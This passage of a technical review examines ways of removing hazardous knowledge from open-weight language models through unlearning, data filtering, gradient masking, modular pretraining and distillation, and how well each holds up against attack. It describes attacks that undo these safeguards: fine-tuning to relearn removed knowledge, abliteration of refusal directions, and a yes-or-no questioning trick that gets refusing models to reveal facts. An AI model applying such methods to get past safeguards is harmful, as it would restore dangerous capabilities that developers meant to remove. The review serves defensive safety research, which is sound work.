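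- Another adaptive attacker removed the top 512 directions from each update altogether and trained only on what remained. This gave 2.7%.

The few-shot attack, which puts five related questions and answers in the prompt, also failed. With RepSelect's settings chosen for this test, Llama scored 0.1% on biology, compared with 51.7% for the original model. The paper calls this measure accuracy in one place and answer probability in another. If it is accuracy on four-way questions, guessing would score about 25%, so 0.1% may mean that the model no longer answers in the expected format.

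Allowing a larger edit made the removal more durable but harmed the model's general performance. With 30 times the usual limit on changes to the model's predictions, the answer probability after relearning fell to 0.5%, but the MMLU score fell from 71.3% to 49.4% (scored differently from the figures above). This fits poorly with the earlier conclusion from CIR that unlearning which disrupts the model adds almost nothing durable.

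These results have other limits. The test sets contain only 95 to 200 examples, and none of the models is close to the size of the best open-weight ones. The main attack always lasted ten passes. Sondej and colleagues chose its learning rate so that recovery levelled off by then, but a different kind of attack might recover more. They also chose each method's settings by its score after the same attack, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. RepSelect still scored much better than the other methods when they compared typical runs instead of the best ones.

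The forget set for WMDP also included paraphrases of every fact in the test, so the results, like those for Minor Component Unlearning, don't show whether RepSelect removes hazardous facts that the developer failed to list. The test examples for the two tendencies were new, so the edits did generalise there, at least until the attack.

### What the bound assumes

Sondej and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why an attacker should have difficulty reversing the edit. Suppose that the edit to a matrix has no part along the top k input directions of G, and that the attacker's update is proportional to G. If G has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the share of the attacker's update that overlaps with the space available to the edit is

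εₖ = (sum of σᵢ² for i > k) / (sum of all σᵢ²).

With singular values of 100, 10 and 1 and k = 2, this share is 1/10,101, or about 0.01%. The attacker's training would then act almost entirely on directions that the edit had not changed.

The first assumption is only roughly true, because RepSelect damps the top directions without removing them, and the weakest of the top k keeps its full size. The second is more doubtful, because it requires the attacker's gradients on the edited model to have the same structure as the developer's gradients on the original. An attacker can use different data or, like the two adaptive attackers, deliberately train in other directions. Even a small share can add up over many steps. The bound also covers only the overlap between two weight changes, not the model's behaviour, so an attacker might restore the answers along directions that the edit never touched.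 The experiments are therefore better evidence of robustness than the bound is.

### Low-rank edits that avoid the retain set

Other methods use low-rank adapters for unlearning and keep them away from directions that are important for the retain set. This protects the model's other capabilities, but it isn't designed to avoid the directions that an attacker would restore.

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, run the retain set through the model and find the main directions of the activations entering each matrix. If P projects onto those directions, the layer computes

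W₀h + BA(I − P)h,

apart from a constant scale factor on the adapter. For an input h that lies entirely within the retain directions, (I − P)h is zero, so the adapter has no effect. Training makes the hazardous answers less likely and teaches the model a fixed safe reply in their place. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a similar low-rank update with a projection on its input side.

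On Zephyr-7B, the method of Ju and colleagues lowered the WMDP biology score from 63.6% to 27.3%, while MMLU fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%. It did unusually little damage to related knowledge, lowering the score on MMLU subjects close to hazardous biology from 64.9% to 63.9%. The other methods compared all reduced MMLU to between 23% and 28% on this task. They were probably poorly tuned, since the original method of Li and colleagues had barely lowered MMLU on the same model.

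The other approach chooses where the adapter starts. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, look for output directions with high variance on the forget set and low variance on the retain set. They take the top eigenvectors of

(1 − β)C_F − βC_R,

where C_F and C_R are the covariance matrices of the two sets (computed without subtracting the average) and β sets the balance. During training, a penalty discourages the adapter from writing along the main retain directions. Keeping at least 95% of the original MMLU score, their best version lowered Zephyr's biology score from 64.7% to 41.8% and its cybersecurity score from 44.5% to 28.4%.

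Neither paper includes a relearning test, and neither does *SCALPEL*. Ju and colleagues tried other languages and jailbreak prompts, which raised the scores to at most 29.5%, but these attacks don't change the weights.

These edits may not survive fine-tuning. They work because hazardous text has a component outside the retain directions, but an attacker who trains on similar text changes the weights along that component too. The method of Xiao, Mo and colleagues may even favour fragile directions. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 on the forget set and 20 on the retain set, and another has variances of 2 and 0. With β = ½, their scores are 40 and 1, so the adapter starts along the first, which is a dominant direction of the forget set. Relearning restores such directions fastest, and RepSelect damps them most.

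In a test of one selective method, fine-tuning restored much of the removed capability. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports a WMDP biology score of 58.4%, far above guessing, after 100 steps of training a low-rank adapter on 100 examples. The method did slow recovery compared with ordinary gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set and reached 64.5% under the same attack.

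### A broader test of selective removal

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, asked whether any existing method could remove a capability from a finished model, withstand an attacker with full access to the weights, and leave related skills intact. The attacks were fine-tuning and abliteration, which deletes refusal directions from the weights. None of the methods did all three.

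The experiments used harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, in models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters. The stand-ins for dangerous knowledge were geography, invented facts about film directors, and concepts such as Harry Potter. The stand-in for a dangerous skill was programming in Perl, with Python and Bash as the neighbouring skills to preserve. Programs were graded by running them, a stricter test than checking whether the code looks plausible.

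The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simpler variant of NPO), and RepNoise, which pushes activations on the target towards random noise. Proud and Fram also tested ways of hardening refusal and four methods that first try to locate a fact or concept in the model.

#### Facts that survived in another format

Two versions of Qwen3-8B that had learned to refuse geography questions refused all 159 in the test. Proud and Fram then had a much weaker model suggest answers and asked the refusing models about each one, for example whether Toronto is the capital of Canada. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. But over all 159 questions, the attack was right 83.7% of the time, slightly less often than the weak model's own most common suggestion (85.2%).

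The deepest RMU edits reduced the models' accuracy at choosing the right completion to between 47% and 60%, but ranking the candidates by the probability of "Yes" still found the right answer for every fact tested. All 24 RMU settings also damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram allowed.

Models trained to resist abliteration, the deletion of refusal directions, kept 89% to 99.9% of their refusals under that attack, but eight steps of fine-tuning were enough to remove refusal.

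#### Skills that collapsed or came back

When RMU edited all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, Perl's success rate declined slowly and then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. Such a sudden drop makes it hard to stop training at the right moment. In three of five further runs, Bash suffered too much damage before Perl reached the target. With Bash added to the retain set, all five new runs failed in the same way.

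Editing a single layer did less damage. All five runs reached the target of removing about half the original Perl performance without too much damage elsewhere. But training on eight examples restored at least half of each model's lost performance.

#### Edits that disappeared in rounding

Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and release the weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which rounds away very small changes. Near a weight of 0.0123, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding erases a change of 0.00001 but not one of 0.0001. In two early Perl runs, the unlearning, measured by the likelihood of correct programs, was 2.3 to 7.2 times weaker in the saved models than it had seemed during training.

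Rounding can also erase an attacker's changes. When the attacker trained on eight examples at a very low learning rate, rounding the model to 16 bits removed 82% of the recovered Perl performance. An attacker can avoid this by raising the learning rate, so rounding is not a defence. A rate ten times higher was enough to keep almost all of the recovered performance.

#### Locating the target first

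None of the four methods for locating a capability gave a clear advantage. One method split a small model's weights into components, and Proud and Fram looked for components whose removal would delete a fact. Weak edits left the fact in place, and stronger ones damaged other facts. A related method lowered accuracy on films from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it harmed neighbouring facts, a much smaller drop than RMU achieved.

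The third method edited features for particular concepts, and most of the edited models resisted relearning. However, several models with edits to randomly chosen features did too, so the resistance may not have depended on finding the right features. The fourth method reset the vectors that represent particular names at the model's input. This reduced recall from those names to 6%, but it requires a separate token for each name, and models like Qwen3 rarely have one.

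### Weighing the two results

Proud and Fram did not test CIR, RepSelect, Minor Component Unlearning or either of the low-rank methods that avoid retain directions, so their negative result is not evidence that RepSelect fails. The two studies largely agree where they overlap, since RMU, NPO, SimNPO and forms of gradient ascent did poorly in both. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning a finished model is not currently enough by itself to justify releasing its weights. Their results support this conclusion well for the methods they tried.

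RepSelect has passed some tests similar to those other methods failed. Its biology edit in Llama survived rounding to 4 bits, which is coarser than bf16. It also survived ten passes over 282 sentences about related facts, a much longer attack than the eight examples that restored Perl.

But nobody has yet shown that RepSelect can remove a skill. The tests of CIR and RepSelect excluded WMDP questions that depend on skill, and a skill such as writing Perl has far more in common with related skills than one fact about a virus has with another. Damping everything that Perl shares with Python might leave little to remove except syntax, which a programmer could easily teach the model again.

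It's also unclear whether RepSelect would pass the Yes-or-No test. Sondej and Yang found that unlearning through the model's final output stopped it from recalling answers but not from recognising them in multiple-choice questions. Changing the model's internal activations stopped both. RepSelect went back to training on the output, so it may leave recognition intact. If a dangerous fact has only a few plausible answers, an attacker could then list them and ask the model to pick the right one.

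## Separating a capability during training or distillation

The edits described so far start from a finished model, in which a dangerous capability may share most of its directions and weights with harmless ones. A developer can also separate the capability during training. Safety training seems to do this to some extent for harmful answers, but only as a side effect. A developer can do it deliberately by leaving dangerous text out of the training data, or by training the model so that the capability ends up in weights that are easy to delete. If the model already exists, the developer can unlearn the capability and then train a new model to imitate the edited one. These approaches have mostly withstood fine-tuning much better than standard unlearning, but they require either more planning or far more computing power.

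### Leaving dangerous text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dangerous biology. To filter this much text with little computation, they had a language model list key terms from hazardous biology papers. About 8% of documents contained at least two of these terms, and the stricter filter discarded them all. In the last tenth of training, a milder version passed such documents to a trained classifier and discarded only those the classifier flagged. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

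WMDP is a poor test for models like these, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also tried a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In this format, the filtered models scored at chance, and their general knowledge seemed unaffected. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models edited with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains low-rank adapters to make the activations for hazardous text perpendicular to the original ones.

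The filtered models resisted fine-tuning much better than the edited ones. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, over ten times as much as existing unlearning methods withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, as expected if that knowledge was never in the weights for harmless text to restore. However, the biology training took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could train for much longer.

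A model trained on filtered data can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made the models worse at this, so it complements filtering. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the abstract. The danger is limited because someone who can find the right passage could often read it without the model's help, though a capable model might still help by explaining and combining several papers.

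The researchers also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models more familiar with biology, which helped them guess.

### Reserving weights for a capability

Filtering relies on accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A more lenient filter would keep more harmless biology but also miss more dangerous text, which the model would then learn from.

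Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, keeps the dangerous text and controls which weights learn from it. Before training, the developer reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the target subject. The training rule then depends on the label:

| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Active | Reserved weights only |
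| Labelled as other subjects | Set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Active | All weights |

On text about the target subject, the whole model makes the prediction and gradients flow back through every layer, but the method erases the gradients for the unreserved weights before the update. On other text, it sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently, which deletes what they learned.

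An earlier version, gradient routing, blocked the gradients at the activations instead. This also changed the gradients that reached earlier layers and made training much less efficient. In a test on Wikipedia, the final model was only about as good as one that had completed 20% of its training on filtered data.

### Why unlabelled examples reach the reserved weights

The unlabelled text may include some of the target subject, and the rule doesn't stop the other weights from learning it. To measure how much they learn, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio of these two token counts, here about 0.7%, the leakage.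 With filtering, the leakage is 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns from all the text that the filter misses.

They attribute this to the separation reinforcing itself. Once labelled examples have trained the reserved weights to predict Spanish, those weights also contribute most to predictions on unlabelled Spanish. Weight updates scale with activations. If the gradients at the output are equal, the outgoing weights of a reserved neuron with an activation of 2 on a Spanish sentence change ten times as much as those of an unreserved neuron with an activation of 0.2. The reserved weights also reduce the prediction error, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

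To check this, Shilov and colleagues measured gradients in a trained model without applying any of the masking rules. Relative to their size, the reserved weights received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. But the other weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so size alone does not explain why so little Spanish leaked into them. The direction of the gradients may also matter.

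Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it was at most 2% even when 40% of the Spanish had no label. This is encouraging, but the models were tiny. The method also makes the model learn more slowly from the text that the developer wants to keep. When a filter missed 1% of the Spanish, the model trained on the filtered data needed only 80% of its training to learn as much English as the model with reserved weights learned in all of its training.

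### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In the more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They compared this method with training on filtered data, using a weak filter that removed articles labelled as biology and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

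The table expresses each model's knowledge as the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss. For example, 5% in biology means that the model's biology loss matches that of an ordinary model after a twentieth of its training. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning steps needed to restore biology knowledge to the ordinary model's level.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
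|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% | 350 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 1% | 62% | 95% | 350 |
| RMU on the ordinary model | – | – | – | 50 |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because they were trained with the same compute on fewer subjects. Masking removed the most biology while keeping far more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. Its advantage over the weak filter is less clear, because it removed slightly more biology but lost much more of the related subjects.

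Relearning took 350 steps, or about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two thirds of the 137 million or so in the original training set. This is much closer to removal than anything RMU achieved. However, the comparison somewhat overstates the robustness of masking, because the masked model had worse general knowledge than the filtered models. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with partly trained filtered models that had about the same general loss, it was only about as robust as the weak filter. It also regained some of its biology faster at first, so part of the deletion may have been superficial.

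These models were too small for WMDP, so the evidence covers only how well they predict text, not whether they could help with anything dangerous. Results were similar when the target was military history and warfare instead of biology.

### Several versions of a model from one run

A developer could in principle give trusted researchers the full model and everyone else a version without the reserved weights. In the Wikipedia experiment, this would have worked badly, because even before deletion the model had only as much biology knowledge as an ordinary model has after 15% of its training. Letting biology text update some of the shared weights raised this figure from 15% to 70%, but it also raised the figure after deletion from 1% to 12%.

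Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for this purpose, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). It adds a small extra MLP, called a module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the MLP part of a layer computes

E₀(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h),

where E₀ is the ordinary MLP, E₁ to E₄ are the modules, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Text on a sensitive subject always trains that subject's module, and trains the shared weights with a probability that the developer chooses. On general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on, so that the shared weights learn to work with or without it.

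The first probability controls how strictly the model separates the subjects. Roland and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 in a test on children's stories, where the "sensitive" subjects were topics such as encounters with aliens. Knowledge of the topics the model was supposed to keep rose from 0.88 to 1.04, measured as a fraction of the ordinary model's compute, as in the table above. But knowledge of the topics it was supposed to lose also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. They used intermediate values in their main experiments.

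With a probability of 0.3, one GRAM model performed almost the same as five separate filtered models on the stories. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on the target subject, did worse:

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, five models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
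| GRAM, one model | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, which shows that children's stories have a lot in common. Methods that separate a subject during training can remove only what is specific to that subject.

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers. The sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. GRAM again roughly matched filtering, and fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt. GRAM produced five versions of the model in one training run, while filtering needed five runs. Although the model never trained with all of GRAM's modules on at once, they also worked in combination, so four modules give 16 possible versions.

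Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which did almost as well. They trained a model without any of the sensitive subjects, froze it, and trained one low-rank adapter for each subject. Leaving out an adapter then gives exactly the filtered model. However, the adapters generally interfered with one another when several were on, and they may lack the capacity for much larger amounts of text. In a separate comparison, building GRAM's modules as low-rank adapters instead of small MLPs made little difference. The separation between subjects therefore came from the rule for which text trains which weights, not from the rank of the modules.

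*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea at a finer scale, isolating many individual facts with sparse masks so that a developer can remove them later.

### Missing labels and larger models

GRAM's main advantage over filtering appeared when half of the training text had no label. Every module was on for unlabelled text, and every weight could learn from it, whereas filtering and the low-rank adapters had to treat this text as general. In models with 400 million parameters, knowledge of the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with each of the other two methods. General knowledge was slightly lower with GRAM, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. As in the Spanish experiment, unlabelled text seems to have trained mainly the modules that already specialised in its subject. Roland and colleagues had to make the modules much smaller to get this result, so the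 method may need careful tuning when labels are scarce.

They also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Models trained on data filtered to remove a subject did worse on that subject than ordinary models, and this gap grew with model size, while the gap on everything else stayed small. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at each size. The gap probably grows because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to a subject and can't be learned from other text.

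The removal also seemed more robust in larger models, but this result is harder to interpret. The attacker always fine-tuned on about 0.5 million tokens per subject. This was about a fifth of the text on that subject in the smallest model's full training data, but only 0.2% in the largest model's, so the attack became much weaker relative to what the larger model had to learn. It was also far smaller than the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, which used 305 million tokens. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and a change in the training procedure made the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model retain virology better than expected.

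The trend also depends on accurate labels. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models may need more accurate filters, because they learn more from each example and might learn dangerous material from even a few missed documents. They cite research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. The concern is reasonable, although learning a dangerous fact differs from learning a planted behaviour. Nobody has tested GRAM with missing labels at the largest sizes, or shown that the separation survives instruction tuning and safety training.

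### Imitating a model that never learned

Unlearning usually changes what a model outputs, so the best it could hope to achieve is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the dangerous data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether this would be enough. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone. They then used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to match the output probabilities of another (the teacher). For each token position, it minimises

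Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)),

where p(t) is the teacher's probability for the token t, q(t) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The result is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The bilingual model learned to match the oracle almost perfectly in both languages. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it on Korean, it recovered the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A student that started from random weights and matched the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The results were similar for models that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

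The two students gave nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from what remained in the weights of the one that had known Korean. Testing a model's ordinary outputs therefore can't establish that a capability is gone, however closely those outputs match those of a model that never had it.

Developers don't usually have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues instead used an ordinary model after unlearning as the teacher. They tried three unlearning methods, including RMU and MaxEnt, and trained a student, starting from random weights, to imitate each unlearned model. The student processed Korean text during training but learned to copy the teacher's uninformative predictions instead of the actual next words. Every student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and some relearned about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

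A student can still learn whatever its teacher's outputs reveal. The RMU arithmetic model gave the least impressive results and had also unlearned least cleanly, with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt. This could be a serious problem for hazardous facts, because models edited with RMU still favoured the right answers in Proud and Fram's yes-or-no test. A student might learn the facts if the distillation text contained such questions.

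### Trading compute for robustness

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. If θ is the list of the unlearned model's weights and N is a list of random numbers like those used to start training, the student begins at

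(1 − α)θ + αβN.

The number α sets how much of each original weight to erase, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and has a small random amount added. With both at 1, the weights keep none of their original values. The student is then trained to imitate the undamaged unlearned model until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

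Larger values of α made the result more robust but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The compute saving may be smaller, because Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and each distillation step also requires running the teacher. A teacher the same size as the student adds roughly a third to the compute per step.

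The WMDP results are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and no noise, so the only damage was shrinking every weight by a quarter. The model relearned biology and cybersecurity more slowly than it did after RMU or MaxEnt alone. But its MMLU score fell from about 55% to 49%, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. With α = 0.35, MMLU recovered only to 37%, and with α = 0.6 it stayed at chance (25%).

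The researchers blame too little training, which seems plausible. They repaired Gemma with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in its original training. In the smaller experiments, repairing a model with α = 0.6 took about 20% to 35% of the pretraining data. The same share for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. So it is unclear whether UNDO would remove hazardous knowledge from a full-sized model without lasting damage.

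### What each approach costs

Filtering, masking and GRAM require the developer to name the dangerous subjects before pretraining. If a subject turns out to be dangerous after that, the developer has to retrain the model or fall back on editing it. GRAM lets a developer choose any combination of subjects after training, but only from those that already have a module. Distillation is more flexible because the developer can identify the danger after the original model is finished.

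The methods also differ in how much labelling they need. A filter has to check every document, although keyword lists make this take little effort. Masking and GRAM still work when some labels are missing, but they need many reliable examples, and masking slows general learning by about 5%. Distillation needs few labels, but a robust result may take most of the compute of another training run. Developers who already distil large models into smaller ones would need little extra compute, since they could unlearn the dangerous subject in the large model first. Distillation would usually be too expensive for someone who has only downloaded an open-weight model, and the original pretraining data may not be available.

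All of these methods also lose some useful knowledge when subjects overlap. Even the weak filter, which removed only biology articles from Wikipedia, left the model slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science. A more precise filter could avoid discarding harmless articles by mistake, but the model would still miss what it would have learned about medicine from the biology articles.
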